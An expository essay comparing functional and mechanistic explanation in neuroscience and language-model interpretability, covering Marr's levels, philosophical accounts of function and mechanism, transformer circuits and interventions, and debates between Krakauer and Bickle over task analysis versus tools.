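# Functional and mechanistic explanation of minds and neural networks

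## Functions, tasks, algorithms and mechanisms

A functional explanation accounts for a behaviour by what a system, or some part of it, does or is for, without specifying what the system is made of. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what each one does and how their organisation produces the behaviour. A thermostat can be explained in both ways. Its function of keeping the room at 20 degrees explains why the boiler fires on a cold night, and its sensor, switch and wire to the boiler explain how. Brains and artificial neural networks are harder to explain in either way. Artificial neural networks are programs made of very many simple numerical units, whose connection strengths come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's rules.

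Neuroscientists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how functional and mechanistic explanations fit together. They disagree above all about whether researchers should start with a task analysis, which means working out what problem a behaviour solves and which steps any solution needs, before looking inside the system. People who study language models now have the same argument and use most of the same vocabulary. The vocabulary is confusing because "function" has at least three meanings, "feature" has two, and "mechanistic" has four by one count.

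### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT, devised the scheme used in most of this literature. He introduced it in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why it solves that one. A cash register, for example, performs addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. The properties of addition don't depend on how the numbers are written. Marr explained why a register should add prices rather than multiply them by pointing to rules that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item alone (the rule for zero). The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't change the total (commutativity), and neither does splitting them into two piles and paying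 for each separately (associativity). Returning an item for a refund brings the spending on it back to zero (inverses). Marr concluded that these rules together define addition, so addition is the right thing for a register to compute.

The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that solve the problem. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals but powers of two are hard, and the reverse is true in binary. Roman numerals make multiplication very hard. A till typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries when a sum passes 9.

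The implementation level consists of the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as the gears in an old mechanical till or the wires and transistors in an electronic one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same carrying procedure without any of these parts. Marr's more extravagant example was a machine that played tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method and was built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

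Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each. Different mechanisms can therefore carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. When Marr wrote, pocket calculators mostly did their arithmetic directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers converted the numbers to binary, added them and converted back. Both would give 7 for 3 + 4, and nobody could tell from the answer which procedure had produced it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises the same difficulty for language models that researchers use as stand-ins for human subjects. A model may solve the same task as people, and so match them at the computational level, but use different representations and search strategies.

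### Three things called a function

In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. In Marr's account, the retina computes one such function. It blurs the array of light intensities that the photoreceptors register, then computes the second derivative of brightness at each point. In symbols this is ∇²G∗I, where I is the image, G is a Gaussian blur, ∗ stands for applying the filter across the image, and ∇² is the second-derivative operator. The result crosses zero where brightness changes most steeply. Marr called the formula a precise specification of what the retina does, from a computational point of view. He also insisted that calling the zero crossings "edges" requires an argument about the world outside the eye, where steep changes in brightness tend to fall at the boundaries of objects. Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) argue in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*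 that philosophers who discuss Marr have largely missed his emphasis on both what a system computes and why.

The "why" brings in a second meaning of "function", which is purpose. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it has stopped. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defined such purposes as "proper functions" in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, an organ's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that led to more organs of that kind. A trained network has no ancestors in that sense. The nearest thing it has to a purpose is its training objective, which for language models is mainly next-token prediction, or predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the objective, because people wrote it down and therefore understand it better than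 the rest of the system. The objective determines what training rewards, but the mapping that the trained network computes may be a different one that still scores well.

In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) identified a third meaning of "function", a role within a larger system. His example was an assembly line, which can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine can do one limited job and the jobs happen in a certain order. A worker does many things in a day, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them helps explain what the line can do. On Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing F in a system, relative to some analysis of what the system can do, if the part can do F there and the analysis succeeds partly by citing that ability. A heart both pumps and thumps, but pumping counts as its function because physiologists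 use it to explain how oxygen, food and wastes are transported, and they use the thump to explain nothing comparable.

A part's purpose and its role can differ. Cummins imagined that flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, or even harmed them a little. Their wings would still function in flight, and an anatomist could still explain flight by the skeleton and muscles. The stopped heart is the reverse case, since it keeps its purpose but has lost its role. Cummins also denied that function explains why a part is there. The contractile vacuole, a small sac in single-celled protozoans, expels excess water in fresh-water species, but marine species that have no excess water also have one. Accounts like Millikan's, which philosophers call etiological because they rest on a part's history, hold that function does explain why a part is there. The two views may be closer than they look, since *Dispositionalism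 and Dysfunction* argues that a Cummins-style analysis can make room for parts that malfunction, which most people had thought only the purpose view could do.

Cummins also gave a test for when describing parts by their roles is useful. Such a description explains most when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind from them, so that the organisation of the parts accounts for much of what the whole can do. One can truthfully analyse the noise of the circulatory system into the noises of its organs, with the heart responsible for the throb, but this explains little because the parts and the whole all just make noise. By the same test, attributing a language model's skill at translation to a "translation part" would explain almost nothing.

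### What a mechanism is

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of the parts it has, what those parts do and how the parts and their activities are organised. Together, these account for one or more phenomena. The example is again the heart, whose parts include four chambers that contract and relax and four valves that stop blood from flowing backwards. An explanation must also include how the parts are arranged and when they operate, because the heart would pump nothing if the same parts were arranged differently or the chambers contracted at the wrong moments.

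The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism that many philosophers now accept, in which entities are responsible for a phenomenon through their organised activities and interactions. It leaves out the word "function" so that it can cover mechanisms that serve no purpose, such as the greenhouse effect. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, finds it a little strange that philosophers roughly agree on what a mechanism is but still dispute which psychological models, if any, explain by describing one.

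A mechanism can contain smaller mechanisms. The heart is part of the circulatory system, and a heart muscle cell has a mechanism of its own. Marr's three levels are different descriptions of the same system, rather than larger and smaller parts of it. In the cash register, the carrying procedure is not a component of addition, and a transistor is not a component of the carrying procedure. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) combines the two schemes by treating the computation as the thing to explain, and the algorithm together with the physical parts as the mechanism that explains it. On this reading, a list of neurons and synapses does not describe a mechanism, because it lacks the rules by which the parts interact. An algorithm that nobody has linked to any neurons does not describe one either.

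Researchers find out what the parts do mostly by interfering with them. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain the idea of cause behind this practice. X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. This is why pharmacologists block receptors and geneticists knock out genes.

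### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, each containing two kinds of components.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes scores over that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It feeds that position's vector into a large bank of units, usually what people mean by a model's neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each unit's value, and compresses the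 result back to the original length. Heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the existing vector, so later layers can still use the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Training fixes the weights, the numbers that govern all these steps. Activations are the numbers that the steps produce, and they change with every prompt.

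Induction heads are a well-known example of how the parts of a mechanism combine. They help a language model given the sequence ABABA to predict B, as it will tend to do. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how some attention heads search for an earlier A and work in combination with others that attend to the token after it. The paper points out that this is only part of the causal path. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B.

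### Features, circuits, ablation and patching

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research that explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of the term. The strictest requires a causal account of what happens between input and output, the loosest covers any interpretability research, and another classifies papers by the community their authors belong to. Only the strictest use connects with the philosophers' definition of a mechanism.

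A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means the internal pattern, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes the property itself, the content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In early work on image classifiers, researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and many researchers now suspect that networks spread each feature across many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations. To recover these directions, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a long learned list. A longer list tends to split one feature into several finer ones, and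 researchers have no agreed principle for choosing the right length.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produce a given behaviour. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a much-studied circuit in a small language model. It consists of attention heads that pick out the indirect object of a clause, so that the model continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

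Finding information in the activations does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use that information. Researchers therefore intervene on the network to test whether it uses the information they find. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average, and check how the behaviour changes. In patching, they copy internal activity from one run into another. A researcher might run the model on the sentence about Mary, run it again with a different name in her place, copy one head's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer shifts back towards "Mary".

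Both methods can show that a part matters without settling what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When an experimenter ablates an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so the measured effect mixes the head's contribution with the rest of the network's response. Patching results can depend on how the experimenter altered the second prompt and on which score measures the change. A stricter approach, causal abstraction, tests whether a simple algorithm and the network respond alike to matching interventions.

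Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level of Marr's three-level scheme, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability there too. Yet the physical parts of a language model are computer chips, and the same weights can run on different makes of chip with their circuits unchanged. Marr's earlier scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), handles this better. It has four levels, including one for an algorithm's commitment to particular mechanisms and another for the hardware that realises them. A circuit of attention heads fits the first of these. In the three-level scheme, it belongs partly to the algorithm level and partly to the implementation level, and authors who seem to disagree about what interpretability has achieved sometimes disagree only about which level to assign it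 to.

### Three claims to keep apart

Much of the dispute over functional and mechanistic explanation runs together a claim about order, a claim about boundaries and a claim about completeness.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers studying brains should, "in most cases", study the task before the parts. This is advice about how to spend research time, and Van Bree describes two alternatives. A bottom-up school starts from the biology, to avoid building mistaken ideas about the mind into the experiments, and a middle-out school starts from candidate algorithms and tests them against brain data.

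On this view, which parts count as the mechanism depends on how the task is described. A heart has no single mechanism, because someone explaining circulation includes the rate of pumping and ignores the sounds, while a doctor explaining the sounds would set different boundaries. Shagrir and Bechtel give a more fine-grained example from the nerve impulse. Physiologists can measure both the changing voltage across the cell membrane and the brief rise in sodium inside the cell, but only the voltage is part of what they want to explain. Similarly, the boundaries of the indirect-object circuit depend on a question about one kind of sentence, whereas a model's layers exist whatever anyone asks about it.

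The completeness claim is that a functional explanation can be complete without mentioning any mechanism. Ku and colleagues supply a good candidate. When researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The proposed explanation is that 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text, and that training on next-token prediction makes the model favour probable outputs even where probability should be irrelevant. This explanation doesn't mention attention heads or neurons. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver would call it a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out the parts.

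Marr accepted the claim about order but rejected the claim about completeness, at least for whole devices. He thought nobody fully understands an information-processing machine without all three levels, though he allowed that one or two may be enough for some individual phenomena. Krakauer and colleagues also want to start with the task, but they think neural interventions can test causes, which behavioural work cannot do.

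The claim about boundaries does not require the claim about order either. A laboratory can record from thousands of neurons and decide afterwards which ones belong to the mechanism, once it better understands what the animal was doing. Researchers often change their description of what they are explaining partway through anyway. The geneticists George Beadle and Edward Tatum began by asking how genes produce an organism's traits, and later came to describe genes as producing enzymes.

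Studying the task first also does not commit a researcher to using the task to decide how to divide a network into parts. Some interpretability researchers hope to find a network's true features, divisions that would exist whatever behaviour was being studied. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, but a researcher who believes in one could still study the task first because it narrows the search. And a psychologist who thinks the explanation of GPT-4's counting errors is already complete has no reason to object to a colleague starting from the weights, and no special insight into where that colleague should draw a circuit's boundaries.

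## The case for studying the task first: Marr and Krakauer

Marr advised researchers to begin with the task because he thought they would understand an algorithm more readily by studying the problem it solves than by examining the hardware it runs on. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, he argued that what has to be computed depends more on the problem than on the hardware. He conceded that experimenters can get at algorithms and mechanisms more easily than at the computational level.

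Marr compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, which he said was impossible. We have to understand aerodynamics before the structure of feathers and the different shapes of wings make sense.

Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye towards the brain. Each responds to light in a small round patch of the scene, called its receptive field. Light in one part of the patch excites the cell, and light in another part inhibits it. Marr agreed that a physiologist can learn how such a cell behaves by tracing its wiring. But the physiologist needs the mathematics behind Marr's formula for the retina to understand why the patch is round and why the two regions have the shapes they do.

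He also described a case in which studying behaviour had limited the possible wiring. Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen spent 14 years studying how houseflies use vision to steer. A fly turns towards a small moving target according to the target's direction and how fast that direction is changing. Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio described this with equations whose form gave the minimum complexity of the connections in the fly's nervous system. The fly's built-in settings suit another fly a few inches away, so it will sometimes chase a distant elephant. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that a fly represents surfaces at all, so anyone who looked for neurons that do would probably be wasting their time.

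Marr's own record is more mixed. With Poggio, he studied stereo vision, in which the brain recovers depth by matching points in the left eye's image to points in the right eye's. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that earlier researchers were so taken with mechanisms that they thought they understood stereo vision well enough to build machinery for it. Yet Marr and Poggio's first algorithm, published in 1976, turned out not to be the one the brain uses. The evidence against it came mainly from psychophysics, which measures how perception changes as an experimenter varies a stimulus. Psychophysics also supplied the best evidence for their second algorithm, from 1979. Their account of the problem was the same both times and was compatible with at least two algorithms, so they needed experiments on human observers to choose between them.

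Starting from the task worked less well for colour vision. Edwin Land and John McCann had asked how a visual system could separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light falling on it. They assumed that lighting changes gradually across a scene while surfaces change abruptly at their edges, so that filtering out the gradual changes would leave the surfaces. Marr liked this analysis of the task, and in 1974 he proposed a plausible way for neurons in the retina to carry it out. By the time he wrote *Vision*, he still admired the style of the analysis but no longer believed it was correct about colour vision or the retina.

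### From neural activity to behaviour

Thirty-five years after *Vision*, Krakauer and colleagues revived the argument for neuroscientists who had far better tools. Some could now use optogenetics to switch chosen neurons on and off with light, and others were mapping connectomes, the complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems. Krakauer and colleagues worried that people who could control a behaviour would think they understood it. They put less weight than Marr on the mathematics of a problem and more on experiments with behaving animals and people, but they agreed that most work on neurons should wait. The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* remarks that most psychologists probably found this obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began arguing about it.

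Their argument starts from the fact that neural activity and behaviour don't correspond one to one. A brain can produce many more patterns of activity than an animal uses in its natural life. Several patterns can produce the same behaviour, and one pattern can serve several behaviours. So an experimenter who makes a leg twitch by stimulating one circuit hasn't ruled out other circuits that could do the same, or learned what else the first circuit is for.

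Artificial laboratory tasks make this worse, because they can evoke activity that never occurs in the wild. Discussing the paper in an April 2026 interview on Jim Rutt's podcast (*EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*), Krakauer compared such tasks to hammering in a nail with an iPhone, which is possible but reveals little about phones. For the same reason, the 2017 paper distinguishes behaviour, which evolved because it helps an animal to survive, from a mere response to a stimulus.

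Krakauer and colleagues accept controlled experiments, but want neuroscientists to check that the controlled version still captures the natural behaviour. Research on zebrafish larvae is a good example. A larva turns both eyes inwards only when it is hunting, to point them at its prey. Researchers learned this by watching larvae swim freely. They could then fix a larva in a block of jelly, show it artificial prey on a small screen, and use the eye movement to tell whether it was behaving as if hunting.

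Krakauer and colleagues use flocking as an example of a behaviour that nobody could work out from its parts. In 1987 Craig Reynolds reproduced it on a computer by giving simulated birds a few simple rules, such as steering towards the average heading of their neighbours. Krakauer and colleagues point out that nobody could have found that rule by dissecting a bird. That seems right, but reproducing a flock with a rule doesn't show that real birds follow it.

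### Filler verbs and mirror neurons

When switching off a circuit disrupts a behaviour, neuroscientists often write that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs, adapting a term from Craver. The experiment has established a causal relation, and the verb restates it as if it were an explanation. They suggest comparing what the experimenter knows with what an engineer would need to know to program a robot to do the same thing. Someone can know which neurons will trigger a behaviour without knowing any of the rules the robot would need.

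In the interview Krakauer put the complaint more strongly, saying that researchers who find a relationship between firing and behaviour should report only a correlation. That is good advice for someone who has only recorded from neurons, but someone who has switched the neurons off and seen the behaviour disappear has learned more than a correlation, and "produces" may be a fair word for the relationship. The 2017 version of the complaint is better because it applies even when the experimenter has found a cause, and concerns what else the verb adds.

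A related mistake is to credit a part with something only the whole can do, which philosophers call the mereological fallacy. Krakauer gave Rutt the example of a patient whose spinal cord has been severed. If someone sticks a pin in the patient's foot, the foot pulls away, but the patient feels no pain, and nobody says that the foot does.

Mirror neurons are the paper's main example. In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues reported neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers reasoned that because these neurons signal the monkey's own intention when it acts, they must signal the other individual's intention when it watches, so the monkey must understand what the other is doing. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experimenters used behaviour to make the neurons fire and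 then inferred understanding from the firing, without anyone running a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. They add that studies of action understanding in patients do not support the mirror neuron account.

The lack of a behavioural test is a more serious problem here than the fallacy. An author could avoid attributing understanding to the neurons themselves by writing that mirror neurons "contribute to" a monkey's understanding, but the evidence would be no better. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which a monkey that understood would behave differently from one that didn't.

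Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behavioural research is for the most part "epistemologically prior" when the aim is to explain behaviour. They mean that neuroscientists can't properly describe the neural basis of a behaviour until someone has studied the behaviour independently. They expect neural and behavioural findings to inform each other after that.

### Slow movement in Parkinson's disease

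The paper supports this conclusion with four cases. The first is bradykinesia, the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Neurologists already knew that patients lose dopamine-producing cells and that dopamine medication partly restores their speed. Krakauer and colleagues say that these findings show when people slow down but not why a lack of dopamine slows them.

In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested whether patients slow down to stay accurate. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) describes the experiment. Seven patients on medication reached for targets at various distances, and a reach counted only if its speed fell within a set range. Each patient had to complete twenty valid reaches of each type. All of them did, and they were as accurate as healthy people at the same speeds, but they needed more attempts. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the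 patients could move at normal speed but were less inclined to use the energy. They called this a loss of implicit motivation, meaning motivation that operates outside awareness.

Neuroscientists later took up this idea of vigour, roughly the speed a person or animal chooses for a movement of a given size. Krakauer and colleagues report that Panigrahi and colleagues designed similar experiments for mice in 2015. They found cells in the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of a movement. When they suppressed those cells with light, the mice moved less vigorously. Krakauer and colleagues argue that nobody could fully interpret that result without the human experiments.

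The behavioural finding is better supported than the explanation. *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed Induced by Threat* describes an experiment in which the threat of a mild electric shock made patients move 8–9% faster and healthy people 13–15% faster. The difference between the groups was not significant, so patients can speed up when they have a reason to. Herz and Brown doubt that bradykinesia saves energy. Very slow movements use more energy than normal ones, and patients use more energy than healthy people when they walk. Patients are also slow to relax a grip, which has no obvious benefit for saving effort. Herz and Brown suggest that patients have general difficulty in switching between holding still and moving. They also question whether seven patients on medication can represent people with severe symptoms who are off it.

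Later experiments on the brain also narrowed the options. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, trained mice to press a weighted lever with the left forelimb for water, then destroyed dopamine neurons on one side of the brain. Eight mice with damage on the right side, which controls the left limb, pressed more weakly and slowly than seven mice with damage on the left. A general loss of motivation should have affected both groups. The mice also remained as keen to drink as before. Mazzoni's "implicit motivation" might still hold if it is specific to movement on one side of the body, but that is a narrower idea than the word "motivation" suggests.

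Liu and colleagues also raised or lowered dopamine for a second or two as the mice pressed, and the vigour of the presses did not change. The drug levodopa restored vigorous pressing without restoring the rapid rises and falls in dopamine. Mice evidently need some steady level of dopamine to move vigorously, but brief changes do not set the vigour of each press, and reaching experiments alone could not have shown this.

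Research on bradykinesia also didn't go straight from behaviour to brain. Before Mazzoni and colleagues did their experiment, researchers had found the loss of dopamine cells, and doctors were prescribing drugs to make up for it, which the patients in the experiment were taking. The experiment still made a real contribution by changing the question that later neuroscientists asked about dopamine.

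### Owls, electric fish and motor learning

Sound localization is the strongest of the four cases. A barn owl hunting in the dark has to work out whether a sound came from its left or its right. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier, so the difference in arrival times reveals the direction. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for using this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, and they meet at a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear first, the detector that responds is one where the left signal has been delayed longer, by just enough to cancel the difference in arrival times. The position of the active detector therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

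Because of Jeffress's proposal, physiologists looked for delay lines and coincidence detectors, and they largely found them in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recording, staining and anatomy would have produced such a rich explanation without the proposal. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The proposal was also a theory about how to solve a problem, so it was more like Marr's task analysis than like the reaching experiments on patients.

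Electric fish are a better example of behavioural work. They generate a weak electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing how the objects distort it. When two fish produce fields at the same frequency, the fields interfere, and the fish shift their frequencies apart. Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda studied this jamming avoidance response in 1963. They picked up a fish's own field in a small tank, changed its frequency slightly and fed it back, and the fish reliably responded. Walter Heiligenberg could trigger and control the behaviour precisely, which helped him trace the circuit from sensory input to motor output. His account is perhaps the most complete of its kind for any vertebrate.

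Researchers in the same area then spent years applying electrical distortions across the whole body of a fish, which fish treat as signals from other fish. Prey distort only a small part of the electric field. Malcolm MacIver, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, and others tracked fish in three dimensions as they caught prey, and used models to calculate the signals that reached the brain. When experimenters imitated those small distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles them differently from signals across the whole body. Researchers who already cared about behaviour had missed it because they were using the wrong stimulus.

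The paper mentions only in passing that Watanabe and Takeda may have first found the jamming response as a reaction to an artificial stimulus, and that its role in the life of the fish became clear later. If so, one of the best cases for studying natural behaviour began with the kind of experiment that Krakauer and colleagues warn against. An artificial task can be a good way to discover a behaviour, provided someone later works out what the animal uses it for.

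The last case is motor adaptation, in which people learn to correct for a disturbance. An experimenter might rotate the path of a cursor on a screen, so that someone who moves straight ahead sees the cursor veer off. The experimenter then measures how the person adjusts. Before he developed his levels, Marr believed he could work out how the brain learns from errors by examining the circuits of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Later researchers made considerable progress in explaining how those circuits do this.

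Psychophysicists then found that people learn in several ways at once in these tasks: from errors, from success and failure, and by deliberately adopting strategies such as aiming to one side. Together these can look exactly like error-based learning in the cerebellum. The mix changes with the task. People who receive instructions and see only where the movement ended solve the problem differently from people who receive no instructions and watch the cursor throughout. Recording from the cerebellum would not have revealed this, since only part of the learning happens there.

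This is good evidence that a neuroscientist can mistake one component of a behaviour for the whole. But Krakauer and colleagues do not name any neural discovery that followed from separating the components, so the case doesn't show behavioural work guiding research on neural mechanisms. They say themselves that much of what researchers know about error-based learning came from studying the cerebellar circuit, which was Marr's original plan.

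### What the task leaves open

Gerbils also locate sounds to the left and right, but Krakauer and colleagues report that they use a different algorithm and circuit from owls. The paper rightly presents this as a compelling example of multiple realizability. The example also shows a limit of task analysis. The description of the problem is the same for both animals, so a researcher could not have learned which algorithm the gerbil uses by refining that description. A researcher who looked for the owl's delay lines in a gerbil would have been testing a clear but incorrect hypothesis.

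Krakauer's answer in 2026 was roughly that a clear hypothesis is better than none, even if it turns out to be wrong. He told Rutt that the paper's use of Marr was "more about the direction of the scientific project" than about the three levels. In his view, researchers should ask what goal a behaviour serves, work out which algorithms could achieve it, and then look for the neural parts. If two algorithms remain possible, neural data can "break the tie". He gave sound localization as an example.

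On this version, behavioural work supplies a short list of candidate algorithms, and researchers can use neural data to choose among them. This is easier to defend than the idea that studying behaviour alone will reveal the algorithm. It also makes neural evidence important, since that evidence settled the question in the gerbil. But the approach depends on the list including the right algorithm. If it doesn't, researchers need neural data to show that every candidate is wrong and to suggest where to look next.

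In the interview, Krakauer was also more generous to other kinds of work than the paper's title suggests. He said he did not want to curtail research at any level of detail, and that biologists have learned a great deal by studying the brain as an organ, as they would a kidney or a liver. A diagram of a few neurons can satisfactorily explain the knee-jerk reflex, but he doubts that anyone will draw an equivalent diagram of what happens when a person understands the word "justice". He sees a connectome, such as the long-completed one for the worm *C. elegans*, as a library to consult after forming a hypothesis.

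Reflexes are consistent with the advice to study the task first, since a neurologist knows what a knee does when tapped before tracing the circuit. But they suggest that the advice matters less when the behaviour is easy to describe. Marr similarly accepted that some effects are explained mainly by the hardware. For example, people can match any colour with a mixture of three primaries chiefly because the human eye has three types of cone, and analysing what vision is for would have been an indirect way to discover that.

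The larger weakness is that Krakauer and colleagues picked four cases to illustrate a view they already held. Krakauer himself called the Parkinson's example "a little bit self-serving". They didn't count the times a careful task analysis led nowhere, as Marr's work on the retina and colour did. Krakauer told Rutt that there are few good examples of neuroscientists working out an algorithm by starting with neural tissue, and a paper published in the same year as his own found that standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal how a microprocessor works. Neither point shows how often starting with the task succeeds. To measure that, someone would have to choose a set of problems before anyone knew how they turned out, and have some groups start from behaviour and others from the brain.

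The cases do support a more modest claim. In each, a better description of what the animal or person was doing changed what the neural results meant, and in the owl and electric fish cases it also guided what researchers looked for.

### Bickle's objection from tools

The philosopher John Bickle thinks new tools have mattered far more to neuroscience than new ideas. In *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (2016), he argues that the field's revolutions over the previous 60 years depended "exclusively" on new experimental tools. He names electrodes that record from single neurons, genetic engineering in mammals, brain imaging and optogenetics. Krakauer and colleagues cite the article and reject its view that molecular biology should be the model for understanding the brain.

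Bickle's most detailed example concerns memory. By the 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that animals learn through long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons. When Richard Morris gave rats a drug that blocks it, they became worse at learning where things were. But the drug might have disturbed the neurons in other ways, and researchers knew that a better drug of the same type wouldn't settle the matter. In 1992 Alcino Silva and colleagues bred mice without the gene for one enzyme, α-CaMKII. Signals passed between these mice's neurons normally, but both long-term potentiation and the learning of places were impaired. This progress came from a technique for removing a single gene and required no new theory of memory.

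In *Putting Theory in its Place*, Bickle goes further and claims that theory in laboratory neuroscience depends on tools "both historically and epistemically". Much of his evidence is about how scientists invented the tools. David Hubel needed an electrode that would survive hours of recording in the visual cortex, and made one from metal by trial and error after glass ones kept bending or breaking. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann wanted to measure the current through a single channel in a neuron's membrane by pressing a glass pipette against the membrane. Bickle says they relied on theory in trying to improve the seal between the two, and failed for four years until they got lucky.

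Krakauer could give a good reply, and much of it is in Bickle's own article. Silva and colleagues tested their mice in a water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden under the surface. Mice have to learn its location from landmarks around the room. In another version, a marker such as a flag shows where the platform is. The altered mice were slow at first when the platform was marked, but caught up with normal mice by the end of training. They never became as quick as normal mice at finding the hidden platform. They also did well in a different maze where a single landmark showed the way out. So the mice could see, swim and learn to escape, but they had trouble learning a place from several landmarks. Without those comparisons, Silva and colleagues would have known only that removing a gene made mice worse at getting out of the water.

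The same is true of the experiments that made optogenetics famous. Ramirez and colleagues, working in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, tagged the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They then reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. The mouse froze when it was returned to the first box. They reported that they had created a false memory, but readers can accept this only if they already accept freezing as a sign that a mouse remembers being shocked. Bickle writes that experimenters "routinely" take such behaviours as indicators of cognitive functions, but Krakauer would want to know whether anyone had checked that they are.

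The reply doesn't answer Bickle's point about what holds a field back. Silva and colleagues already had the water maze and the hypothesis, but they needed the tool to do their experiment. Similarly, in the 2017 paper's own first example, Panigrahi and colleagues could not have used light to suppress particular cells in a mouse's striatum before optogenetics was invented. *Why have “revolutionary” tools found purchase in memory science?* (2023) takes a more moderate view than Bickle, arguing that historians need to look at such tools in context, including how scientists' adoption of one tool relates to their adoption of others.

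Bickle and Krakauer are also partly explaining different achievements. Neher and Sakmann's pipette let biologists discover how ion channels work, which doesn't require analysing an animal's behaviour. Krakauer's argument covers only research into how brains produce behaviour. Within that area, Silva's experiment connected an enzyme to spatial learning but didn't show how a mouse works out where the platform is. To refute Krakauer, Bickle would need a case in which researchers used a new tool to discover an algorithm before they had thought much about the task.

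Hubel's electrode comes closest. It let physiologists map the receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex, and Hubel was not working from a theory of what vision has to compute. Marr's best example of what the study of neurons can't explain is why the retina's receptive fields are round, and he could ask that question because physiologists had already found those fields with electrodes.

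## The case for starting from the parts

Someone studying a trained network can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any run, and change any number to see what happens, whereas David Hubel could record from one neuron at a time. This makes it practical to take the network apart first and then ask what the parts do, the reverse of what Krakauer and colleagues recommend for brains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this reverse engineering and contrasts it with choosing a concept in advance and searching the network for components that match it.

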